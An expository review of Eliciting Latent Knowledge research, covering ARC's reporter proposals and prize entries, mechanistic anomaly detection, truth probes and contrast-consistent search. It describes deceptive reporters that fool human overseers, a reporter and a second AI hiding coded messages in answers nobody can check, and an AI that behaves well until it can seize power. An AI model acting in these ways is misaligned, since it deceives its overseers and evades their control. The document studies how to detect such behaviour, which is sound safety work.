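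**Complexity.** A reporter that imitates a human has to contain the whole human model of the world and a procedure for doing inference in it. The direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's Bayes net, so it should be simpler. But the breaker can make the predictor's net larger. If the predictor computes with physical fields, a rule that finds the number of people in a room might have to go through atoms, molecules and solid objects. The rule can keep growing while the human model stays the same size, until the direct translator is more complex than the reporter that imitates a human.

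**Penalizing computation time** might favor the direct translator, because it can look up results the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to work out what a human would infer. A larger net makes the lookup slower but may also save the direct translator more work, so the complexity counterexample doesn't carry over directly. The breaker instead supposes that the training questions never require hard inference. For example, an encrypted message on the video would be very hard for the human simulator to decode, but the predictor can't decode it either, so the direct translator has no advantage. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would give the direct translator an advantage.

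**Late-computed variables.** This penalty counts the reporter's own computation plus all the computation behind the variables it reads. It is meant to favor the direct translator, which can read facts about the diamond from earlier stages of the predictor, over the human simulator, which needs the video that the predictor computes last. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which rips long after the theft. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips.

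The breaker changes the order of events so that the robber first rigs the camera to hide any theft from humans, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor now works out what the humans will believe before it works out what happens. A bad reporter can save time by answering "the diamond is safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond will be safe or that the humans will think so.

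**Working with many predictors.** ARC considered a penalty equal to the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. The direct translator depends on the details of one predictor. For example, it might detect a diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would be meaningless in a different net. But a human simulator could memorise the intended predictor, quickly check before each answer that it is working with that predictor, and give nonsense answers if it isn't. It would then work with only one predictor too. Memorising a complicated predictor would make the reporter complicated, so a complexity penalty might rule this out. That penalty doesn't help if the predictor's net is huge but follows from a few simple rules, as a simulation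 of many atoms might.

**Inconsistency across inputs.** Overseers could also compare a reporter's answers to different inputs. Suppose that two break-ins are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one of the videos. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one should arouse suspicion. The human simulator considers each input separately, and to look consistent it would have to anticipate a vast number of other inputs that the overseers might choose. Honesty could turn out to be the cheapest way to stay consistent. (Contrast-consistent search, a later method for finding truth directions without labels, relies on a much simpler consistency check.)

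The breaker replies that a bad reporter can simply look consistent by giving whatever answers pass the checks that humans can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. Otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth, but people choosing between consistent stories usually also prefer the simpler one. Cheating may also take little computation, because the checks depend mostly on the human model and the work needn't grow with the predictor. For a large enough predictor, cheating would then take less computation than translation. They consider this argument far from conclusive, and think that some consistency check may still give the direct translator a large advantage.

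ARC first thought the core of the problem was finding any loss that prefers the direct translator. After working through the penalties, Christiano and colleagues were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. They saw promise in penalizing computation time. They also saw promise in penalizing reporters that work with many predictors when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor, which they thought was the typical case. Even a reporter that wasn't fully honest could be useful, because if it did some direct translation internally to save time, researchers might be able to extract that part.

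The complexity counterexample also depends on translation being complicated. If a language model stored its estimate of whether each statement is true along a single direction, a linear probe could translate it with one weighted sum. But a direction for what most people believe would be just as simple, so a preference for simple reporters wouldn't favour the truthful one.

### The ELK prize

ARC ran a contest for new strategies in January and February 2022. An entry didn't have to solve ELK, but it had to work against every counterexample ARC had already described. Together, these counterexamples described a world with nine features that make ELK hard. In that world, translation can be arbitrarily complex, the predictor's net can be arbitrarily large yet have a short description, and the predictor can sometimes compute what humans will believe before it computes the truth. Entrants could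 also argue that some of these features were impossible or contradicted each other. A counterexample is weaker evidence about an ordinary model the more of these features it needs, because an ordinary model may have only a few of them.

*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

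Some entries rewarded reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. This should count against the human simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But the simulator could vary its answers by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. Other entries penalised any reporter that would be useful for predicting human beliefs, and ARC replied that a human simulator could scramble its own workings so that nobody could reuse them. Both kinds of entry earned only honourable mentions.

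The largest group of prizewinning proposals trains the reporter to give answers that help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random stories would not help much. However, the reporter and the second AI could develop a code. The reporter could convey information through its phrasing, and if the overseers prevented this, it could hide messages in answers that nobody can check, such as answers about what is happening on the far side of the moon.

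One proposal was to penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose that in a series of thefts, the robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then 0.5 seconds, then 0.25, and so on. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames of video. The human simulator, which reported the first nine thefts, suddenly says that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator keeps giving the same answer. ARC replied that a small change in the predictor's state doesn't always mean a small change in the world. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting "not" changes the state only slightly but may greatly change the world it describes.

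Several people suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. The first would be honest because translation is easy for a simple predictor, and each later one would need only a small update. Many machine-learning researchers have a similar intuition that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor later develops a second, completely different way of predicting. The reporter then needs a new translation, and adding a human simulator for those cases might be easier than learning one.

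Other entries proposed limiting or compressing what the reporter can read, or using the reporter's answers to edit the predictor's state and checking that the consequences made sense. ARC found a counterexample to each, but some of these counterexamples required extra assumptions. For instance, ARC was unsure whether a dishonest way of compressing the predictor's state would be computationally feasible.

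### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Christiano and colleagues had also suggested examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. Over the following year, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved almost entirely to a version of this idea, which it describes in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which flags unusual inputs or outputs, a mechanistic one flags cases where a model arrives at a familiar output in an unfamiliar way.

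The method starts with trusted examples in which the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Researchers use the predictor's weights and the kinds of input it receives to explain why it so often predicts a picture of a diamond. When a new plan leads to the same prediction, they check whether that explanation still applies. For example, the normal explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the arrangement of atoms changes, so the explanation no longer applies.

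This approach doesn't need a reporter, and nobody has to find the variable for "diamond" in the predictor's net. However, an alarm shows only that the picture has an unusual cause, not what that cause is.

A real explanation would combine many reasons, and the trusted examples might include some rare cases of tampering. ARC therefore picks a small number ε, larger than the share of the pattern that tampering could account for. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the pattern. The detector raises an alarm if any plausibly good set fails to explain a new case.

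Suppose that reason A accounts for 60% of the trusted examples, B for 39.9% and C for 0.1%, and that ε is 0.5%. A and B together account for 99.9%, so they form a plausibly good set without C. Every plausibly good set must include both A and B. The detector therefore accepts a new case that depends on B but flags one that depends on C. The flag is correct if C is tampering, but a false alarm if C is a rare but harmless reason.

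In an interview, Filan (2023) put a harder case to Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report. Filan imagined an AI that checks the date every day and plans to take over on day 50. Its reasoning on day 50 might look the same as on any other day. Xu replied that an explanation of its good behaviour in training would have to include that the check always found it was before day 50. This would no longer be true on day 50, so the detector would raise an alarm. But an AI trained before 2024 might also contain a harmless check on the year, which would set off the same alarm.

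Xu thinks such false alarms are manageable if the new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, because a detector trained on a million examples should encounter a new mechanism only about once in a million cases. In deployment, however, the detector has to recognise old reasoning applied to new situations. For example, it should not flag an AI that learned to add small numbers and now uses the same procedure on larger ones. Filan objected that someone who learns chess is also reasoning in a familiar way if the reasoning is described at a high enough level, but at that level "play nice until you can take over" is a single way of reasoning too. Xu called the objection "extremely valid".

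The same problem arises in the SmartVault. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted examples, a clever new defence is as unfamiliar as tampering. ARC's tentative answer uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence really works, both readings look normal because of a common cause, the diamond being safe. A robber who fools both sensors has to interfere with each of them, so the normal readings have no such common cause. ARC put the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

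### A former researcher's criticism

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. If no nanobots appeared in the trusted examples, it is hard to see how a detector could treat the AI's defence as normal and still flag tampering. Others at ARC agreed that false alarms would occur but expected them only in quite outlandish situations. Matolcsi thought a new type of drill might be enough to cause one, but added that the disagreement had little content while nobody had an algorithm or even an idea of what one would look like.

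ARC had also studied an easier problem, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer. The detector must identify when a fast, untrusted model disagrees with the slow one, without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubted that this was feasible either. An exhaustive search through all possible chess games and a strong chess network will often choose the same move, but the network's activations may not correspond to any part of the search.

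A newer proposal relied on tampering being fragile. If an AI carries out only half of an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond, but all the cameras will show the same thing. Half of a tampering plan might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Matolcsi liked this idea but pointed out that an AI could hire people to do the tampering, in which case half a plan might achieve nothing. If the robber tampers with the cameras, an honest AI that defends only half of them will also leave the cameras showing different things.

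Matolcsi applied a version of Filan's worry to an AI that behaves well only until it can seize power. Such an AI always does whatever will bring it the most power in the long run, so it arguably turns on its overseers for the same reason it behaved well before.

An ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the series to which this criticism belongs, counted false alarms among the most serious objections. The researcher thought the best reason for ARC's work was to develop a formal theory of explanations for neural networks, whatever its eventual uses. Someone who had returned to ARC wrote a longer reply in 2026. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, as needing no explanation. Matolcsi worried that "the model tells the truth" might end up among them. ARC now intends to explain everything that a network computes and to take only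 facts about its input data as given. This answers that objection, but not the case of the nanobots.

### Where ARC's work stands in 2026

Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plans. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's overview, describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

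ARC now wants to calculate how a network will behave from its weights instead of running it on many samples. A developer could then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action too rare to appear in any test, and train the model to make that action less likely. ARC's guiding conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any network architecture, such a calculation can be at least as accurate as sampling, on average over random instances of that architecture. For simple networks called multilayer perceptrons, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. But trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and according to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying such structure and using it in an estimate.

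Christiano has returned to ARC as executive director. *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes the two bets behind ARC's current work, which are that everything a computation does has a good explanation and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first is very likely true and the second is less likely than not, and gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success. If the approach fails, this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months. Christiano still believes explanations would make it possible to train a model on the causes of what the cameras show, but ARC has done little on this recently because finding the explanations in the first place is probably harder. The current plan doesn't include a reporter, so ARC is approaching ELK only indirectly.

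### Evaluation-Conditioned Training

Other researchers have continued to propose training strategies. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) present *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* partly as a way to elicit latent knowledge. They add a description of the evaluator to every training example. After training, they tell the model that a better evaluator than any it has seen will judge its answer, and hope it answers to that evaluator's standard.

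In their first experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing from four slanted points of view, two progressive and two conservative, with a label naming the point of view. They then tested it on 1,350 new pairs of prompts with the label "unbiased". An AI judge rated 64.8% of the pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model, given the same instruction, scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered just under half of the drop caused by the slanted training.

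The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, with s between 0.5 and 1.5. The label gave s as a percentage of its maximum, so it ranged from 33% to 100% in training. In the test, it was set to 0%. The model agreed with 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. However, it learned to follow the label in only six of the nine training runs.

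In about half of these training examples, s was below 1, so the model earned more reward for correcting a wrong answer than for agreeing with it. When given the 0% label, the model only extended a pattern it had already learned from correct feedback. Without the label, agreeing and correcting would earn the same reward on average, so the untagged reward gave the model no reason to become more honest. In the SmartVault, nobody can provide correct feedback on the plans that matter.

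Some entries to the Alignment Research Center's contest had proposed something very similar. They suggested training a reporter on the judgments of increasingly careful overseers, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then asking it for the answer of an overseer numbered far higher than any in the training data. The center replied that the simplest way to fit such data is probably to model how people produced each judgment, given the overseer's number. A reporter that did this could behave badly when given a number that the process could never have produced. The same objection applies to a label for an evaluator who has never existed.

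Harris and colleagues discuss this possibility and expect a model to rely on the label to some extent, because it often contains the best available information about the evaluator. They are uncertain, though, and think the problem deserves more attention. They aim for improvement rather than a guarantee in every case, and the results are encouraging by that standard.

Both experiments are too easy as tests of ELK, though, because people can judge the answers themselves. If the label instead described an evaluator who always knows where the diamond is, the direct translator would report the transistor trick, while a reporter that imitates the most careful human would miss it. Both could fit the training data equally well. To tell them apart, an experiment would need questions that every evaluator used in training would get wrong but for which the model has computed the right answer.

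## Why a direction that fits the labels may not report what the model knows

A linear probe is about the simplest possible reporter. Researchers who train one on labeled statements such as "Paris is in France" are following the baseline strategy of Christiano and colleagues, so the probe can fail in the same way, by fitting every label for the wrong reason. An example with a two-number activation shows how this can happen.

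### Recipes for finding a direction

The simplest recipe subtracts one average from another:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation for true statements and μ₀ is the average for false ones. Among weight vectors of a given length, the one pointing along μ₁ − μ₀ puts the two classes' average scores furthest apart. Li and colleagues call this method mass mean shift, and most later papers call it difference of means. It weights every example equally and does not account for how the activations scatter around their averages.

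Logistic regression starts from the probe's output probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and adjusts w and b to minimise

average of −log(probability given to the correct label) + λ|w|²

The first term is largest for confident mistakes. Examples that the probe already gets right with confidence have almost no effect, so the difficult examples largely determine w. The second term keeps the weights small. Without it, the weights would grow without limit on perfectly separated data, because doubling them makes every correct answer more confident. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) sets λ to 0.001.

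Representation engineering finds concept directions mostly without labels. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *Representation Engineering*, where they studied directions for honesty, emotion, risk and many other concepts. To find a direction for truthfulness, they put each statement into a template that asks the model to consider the statement's truthfulness and ends with "The amount of truthfulness is". They record the activation at the last token, group the statements into pairs, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and scale each difference to length 1. The direction is the first principal component of these differences, which is the unit vector v for which v·d varies most across the differences d. They then use labels to decide which end of v means "true". Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough, and random pairs often work. For honesty, they instead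 compare activations for the same text under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest.

This method finds whatever varies most between the paired texts, which the experimenter hopes is the concept. Zou and colleagues report that a small fraction of runs do much worse than the rest, because the few statements in the sample happen to differ in some superficial way and the component captures that difference.

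Zou and colleagues tested their truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The standard test takes the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, and the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat scored 29.9%. Choosing the answer that scored highest along the truthfulness direction raised this to between 65.9% and 69.8%, depending on where the example statements came from. They go too far in attributing the low standard score largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly gives answers that deviate from its internal concept of truth. When they asked the model to describe how truthful each answer was, it scored 59.2%, so a different question closes most of the gap. A model can also give a popular misconception a high probability as the next piece of text without asserting it.

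Researchers can also take a direction from a sparse autoencoder, by picking a component that responds more to true statements than to false ones.

### A direction that fits the labels and is wrong

Suppose an activation in the SmartVault's predictor consists of two numbers, (t, 3h). Here t is the predictor's conclusion about the diamond (1 for safe, −1 for gone), and h is what a person watching the video would believe, on the same scale. The factor of 3 means only that the network happens to store the viewer's belief as a larger number.

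The overseers can label only the cases where the video shows what really happened, so t and h agree throughout the training data. The activation is (1, 3) when the diamond is safe and (−1, −3) when it is gone. The difference of means is

w = (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6)

and the constant b is 0, because the two averages lie on opposite sides of zero at the same distance. The table compares this probe with one that reads only the predictor's verdict.

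| What happened | Activation | Score with (2, 6) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, looks safe | (1, 3) | +20 | +1 |
| Diamond gone, looks gone | (−1, −3) | −20 | −1 |
| Diamond gone, looks safe | (−1, 3) | +16 | −1 |
| Diamond safe, looks gone | (1, −3) | −16 | +1 |

The first two rows are the training cases. Both probes classify them correctly and would have an AUROC of 1 on any number of held-out cases of the same kind. In the third row, a robber has taken the diamond and put a picture in front of the camera. The fitted probe scores this case +16, which wrongly classifies the diamond as safe. The direction (1, 0) scores it −1, which is correct. The predictor's verdict was available as the first coordinate of the activation, but the recipe still chose a direction that mostly tracks the viewer's belief.

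Logistic regression would do no better. Both training activations lie on the line through the origin and (1, 3), so training only moves w along that line. The paired differences also lie on it, so representation engineering finds the same direction.

The outcome depends on which of the two numbers is larger. If the activation is (at, bh), the difference of means is (2a, 2b) and the faked case scores 2(b² − a²). So the probe gives the right answer only if a is larger than b, meaning that the predictor stores its own verdict as the larger number. Nothing in the SmartVault story makes that likely or unlikely.

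Adding one correctly labelled case of tampering would help logistic regression but not difference of means. Suppose the training data also include (−1, 3) with the label "gone". With a weak penalty, logistic regression now finds a direction close to (1, 0), which leaves the widest gap between the two classes. For difference of means, the average for "gone" becomes (−1, 0), so w is (2, 3), and a cut-off halfway between the two averages is 4.5. The faked case scores 7, so the probe still classes it as "safe". The choice of method can therefore matter a lot, but only once the data include a case where t and h differ. But the owner of the SmartVault needs the probe for tampering that nobody knows how to label.

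Truth probes also pick up properties that accompany truth in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, one of them in two versions, on questions where truth conflicts with some other property. In one set, the user asks a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" and wants the answer in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the probes had an AUROC below 0.4, and most were below 0.2, so they usually ranked the wrong answer above the right one. The exception scored 0.956 on this set but 0.000 on another, where it ranked every wrong answer above every right one.

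Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe with ordinary logistic regression. Most of its training data resembled that of an earlier probe that had scored 0.105 on the bracket questions. They added questions where the model was instructed to give the wrong answer, but labelled the answers by whether they were true. These additions serve the same purpose as the labelled case of tampering. The new probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the bracket questions, on a set where the false answer was more likely than the true one, and on a set where the model played a character who privately believed the false answer. This is good evidence that the earlier probe failed more because of its training data than its training method. But informed people agree on the answers to all these questions, so a probe that detected what informed people accept would pass the same tests.

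Labels can also leave open which property a probe has learned. Mallen and colleagues point out that if a model answers every training question correctly, a probe fitted to those answers could be learning either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. Li and colleagues found that in LLaMA-7B, a second truth probe, fitted at right angles to the first, still did better than chance. They take this to mean that truth occupies several dimensions, but the second probe might instead have found something that tends to accompany truth in TruthfulQA.

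### A fact with no direction

In the first example, a good direction existed but the recipes didn't find it. A model can also have all the information needed to answer a question without having a direction that represents the answer.

Suppose there is a lamp in the vault. Let p be 1 if the lamp is on and −1 if it is off, and define q the same way for the lamp as shown in the video. The video matches the vault when p equals q. If the activation is (p, q), the matching cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the mismatched cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each pair averages to (0, 0), so the difference of means is also (0, 0) and gives no direction.

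No other linear probe can separate the classes either. The weights cancel when the scores of the two matching cases are added, and also when the scores of the two mismatched cases are added, so both sums equal 2b, where b is the probe's bias. Scoring both matching cases above zero would require 2b to be positive, and scoring both mismatched cases below zero would require it to be negative, so no probe can do both. Logistic regression gives every case a probability of one half. The paired differences vary equally in every direction, so their first principal component is arbitrary.

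Comparing two numbers is enough to find out whether the video matches the room, but a researcher who saw these results might conclude that the predictor has no information about it. Othello-GPT seems to be a similar case. Suppose a network stores whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, and also whose turn it is. The piece is then black if it belongs to the player about to move and it is black's turn, or if it belongs to the opponent and it is white's turn. That would explain why linear probes for "black" and "white" did poorly, while linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were almost perfect.

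A later layer may compute whether p and q match. For example, it could have two units that each output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If p and q are each 1 or −1, and the units' inputs are p + q − 1 and −p − q − 1, their outputs add up to 1 when p and q match and to 0 when they don't, so a linear probe on that layer succeeds. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a consistent finding by Marks and Tegmark. As statements combine more claims with "and" and "or", truth probes work better in later layers, perhaps because the model first evaluates the parts.

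But training builds such units only if they improve the model's output. The predictor needs q to draw the lamp in the video and may need p for other predictions, such as the electricity bill, but it may never need to compare the two. A nonlinear probe could make the comparison itself, but a powerful enough one could also compute what a human viewer would conclude.

### What a report of belief needs

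A direction gives only a number, even when it separates the right cases. To treat that number as the model's belief, we need to know which proposition the number is about. We also need reason to think that the number reflects the model's own view, that the model uses it as a belief, and that it will be accurate for questions outside the training data.

Zou and colleagues read their honesty direction at every token of a reply to detect lies as the model writes. In one demonstration, the user says "You killed a person but don't want to get caught" and asks what the model would tell the police. The model answers that it would claim self-defence, and the readings indicate much more dishonesty than when the same model admits to having copied homework. But the reply does answer the user's question. The high reading seems likely to reflect either the story for the police or the presence of lying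 as a topic, and neither would mean that the model is deceiving its user.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for a belief-like representation (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) address most of the other needs. We can test how useful these criteria are by asking whether a direction for human opinion, such as h in the SmartVault, would also meet them.

**Accuracy** matters because beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We would start by assuming the speaker is right about whether there are chairs in the room, not about monetary policy. The test questions must therefore have settled answers, which excludes claims such as "humans have free will". But on such questions, truth coincides with "true and believed by most Westerners", "true and easily verifiable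 online" and "accepted by the scientific community". A direction for any of these properties would look accurate, and so would h.

A truth probe's high accuracy can depend on a simple property of the test set, such as the absence of negation. Azaria and Mitchell trained truth probes on statements without negations and got high accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had also trained on some other negated sentences.

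Coherence also covers combined statements, so a method that works for two sentences should still work when "and" joins them. The experimenter can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe on this kind of requirement. But what most people believe is also fairly coherent, at least about simple statements, so h would do well on this test too.

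**Uniformity** rules out a direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers, even if it separates the classes perfectly in both. This criterion is most directly relevant to new questions, since a probe's success on geography alone gives little reason to trust it on medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that requiring uniformity is partly a matter of convenience for us. A model might represent truth differently in different subjects, in which case it would in some sense have beliefs but no single representation of them. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a recent hypothesis that truth directions range from ones that work in many subjects to ones that work in only one. Even a uniform direction may not represent truth, since human opinion could have one just as easily.

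**Use**, or whether the model relies on the representation as a belief, is hard to test. Experimenters know what to expect when they edit simpler representations. If they change "people" from plural to singular inside the model, it should predict "is" instead of "are". But a model's beliefs affect its behaviour only in combination with other things, such as its goals. A model that informs people and one that deceives them both do better with true beliefs, but they will say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore think there is no comprehensive test of use yet.

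Use is still the criterion most likely to expose h. If t is the predictor's verdict on the diamond, changing it should change predictions about physical things, such as the reading on a scale under the pedestal, while changing h should change predictions about what the guards say and do. The experimenter therefore has to check predictions that t and h would affect differently. A common test asks the model whether a statement is true or false and checks whether an edit changes the answer. If the model answers as a typical person would, editing a direction for human opinion could also change that answer.

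### Whose view

A model that has learned from human text can write as a scientist, a conspiracy theorist or a character in a novel. If its activations contain what each of these would accept as true, a probe might pick up any one of those views. Schouten and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues that used short stories in which the main character may be mistaken. In that work, linear probes could accurately decode both what the character believes and what is true in the story.

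Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a truth probe's scores shift toward the beliefs of the character a model is playing. For each of 10 historical figures and 5 generic people from the past, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character, it identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time. But the probe's score for falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

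Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a direction that separates what a character would endorse from what they would reject. Its cosine similarity with the truth direction was −0.003. Random directions in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular, so this doesn't show that the model has a specific mechanism for keeping the two apart. But it makes it unlikely that the truth probe was simply tracking the character's opinion. The probe could still have been tracking what people believe today, since they also reject the aether.

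Probe readings are harder to interpret for statements that people disagree about today. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) compared truth probes' readings of controversial statements on 12 topics in eight models, each playing a liberal or a conservative. With one exception, the statistically significant differences between the two personas went in the direction expected from their politics. These models may have no view on such questions apart from the one they are currently voicing. If they do have one, we can't find it by checking the probes' accuracy, because there is no agreed answer to compare the readings with.

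The design of a comparison can also make a probe look better than it is. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from 15 personas who reject established facts. For example, the assistant might say that the Moon landing was real, while the conspiracy theorist says that the government filmed it on a Hollywood set. Most of the earlier probes separated the two kinds of answer well on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed an instruction to play a persona, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction.

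When von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the same persona instruction, the score of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, while their own probe stayed at 0.976. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests of rival properties almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the same-persona test. Something other than those three properties must have caused the low score, and the researchers don't know what.

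To decide which answers count as lies, they had to define what the model believes. They defined its "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. This practical definition gives the experiments a clear target, but it defines the model's belief by its output. A probe that matches this belief has recovered something the assistant would have said anyway, while ELK is about facts the system may never state.

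### Whether a simple probe can imitate a person

The optimists' best argument is that a linear probe is too simple to simulate human judgment. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that a human simulator has to do inference in a human model of the world. A weighted sum of 4,096 numbers can't do that inference. For example, it can't generate possible ways to tamper with a camera and determine which ones a person watching the video would notice. A linear probe can therefore output human opinion only if the model has already computed that opinion and stored it along a direction.

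This is an advantage over the reporters that ARC considered. Restricting the reporter to one weighted sum is like taking the complexity penalty to its limit, and it rules out any reporter that has to do complicated computation of its own. But it also rules out honest reporters that need more than one weighted sum, as in the lamp example.

However, the first worked example didn't require the probe to simulate anyone. The predictor had already computed h, and the probe only had to give it a large weight. A model trained on human text plausibly computes things like h. Representing what a writer believes and what readers will accept helps it predict how an editorial or a forum argument will continue. The results on story characters and historical figures suggest that models represent the opinions of particular people. General public opinion should be at least as useful to represent, since it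 affects much more of the text.

Even if a model has only a few directions of this kind, as an optimist might expect, we could not reliably tell them apart with questions on which people have no opinion. Such questions would catch a probe that reads only human opinion, but not one that mixes human opinion with the model's own view. On a hard question about a newly designed protein, a direction for human opinion should give a reading near the middle, while a direction for the model's view could give a confident one. But a mixed probe can also pass this test. If viewers have no opinion about the diamond, h is 0 and the activation is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so the faulty probe (2, 6) scores +2 or −2, which is right both times. It still labels the diamond safe when a robber has put up a fake picture, because the viewers then have a wrong opinion.

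The worry is weaker for a model that wasn't trained on human writing. Little in Othello-GPT's training would lead it to represent what a spectator would think of the board. But it doesn't take sentences as input either, so nobody could fit a truth probe to it from labelled statements. A language model may well have a general direction for the truth of sentences because it was trained on so many of them, and people wrote most of them because they believed them or wanted others to.

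## Finding truth without labels, and the proof that consistency is not enough

Labels limit a truth probe because people can label only what they can check. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without labels. They reasoned that truth has a logical structure, since a clear-cut question can't have both "yes" and "no" as its answer, and that few other features of a language model are likely to share it. A search for this structure could also use questions nobody can answer, which labelled training has to leave out.

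### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts from a set of yes-no questions. The experimenter writes out each question once with each answer to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The experimenter then runs both texts through the model and stores the activation at the last token of each.

The texts in a pair differ in both their last word and their truth, and the last word has a large effect on the activation. To remove that effect, the experimenter subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. Suppose one number in the activation is about 5 after "Yes" and about 1 after "No", and is 0.5 higher when the text is true and 0.5 lower when it is false. If half of the correct answers are "yes", the averages are 5 and 1, and subtracting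 them leaves +0.5 for true texts and −0.5 for false ones. If every correct answer were "yes", the averages would be 5.5 and 0.5, and the subtraction would leave 0 everywhere. This step therefore suits a set of questions balanced between "yes" and "no" answers.

A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

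loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. The table gives both losses for three possible pairs of probabilities.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
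| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is the kind of pair that Burns and colleagues hoped for. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text, as in the middle row, is perfectly consistent but useless, and only the confidence loss penalizes it. The consistency loss rules out a probe that outputs 0 (false) for every text, which would have no confidence loss.

The two probabilities rarely add up to exactly 1, so the final answer is the average of the two estimates of "yes", p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

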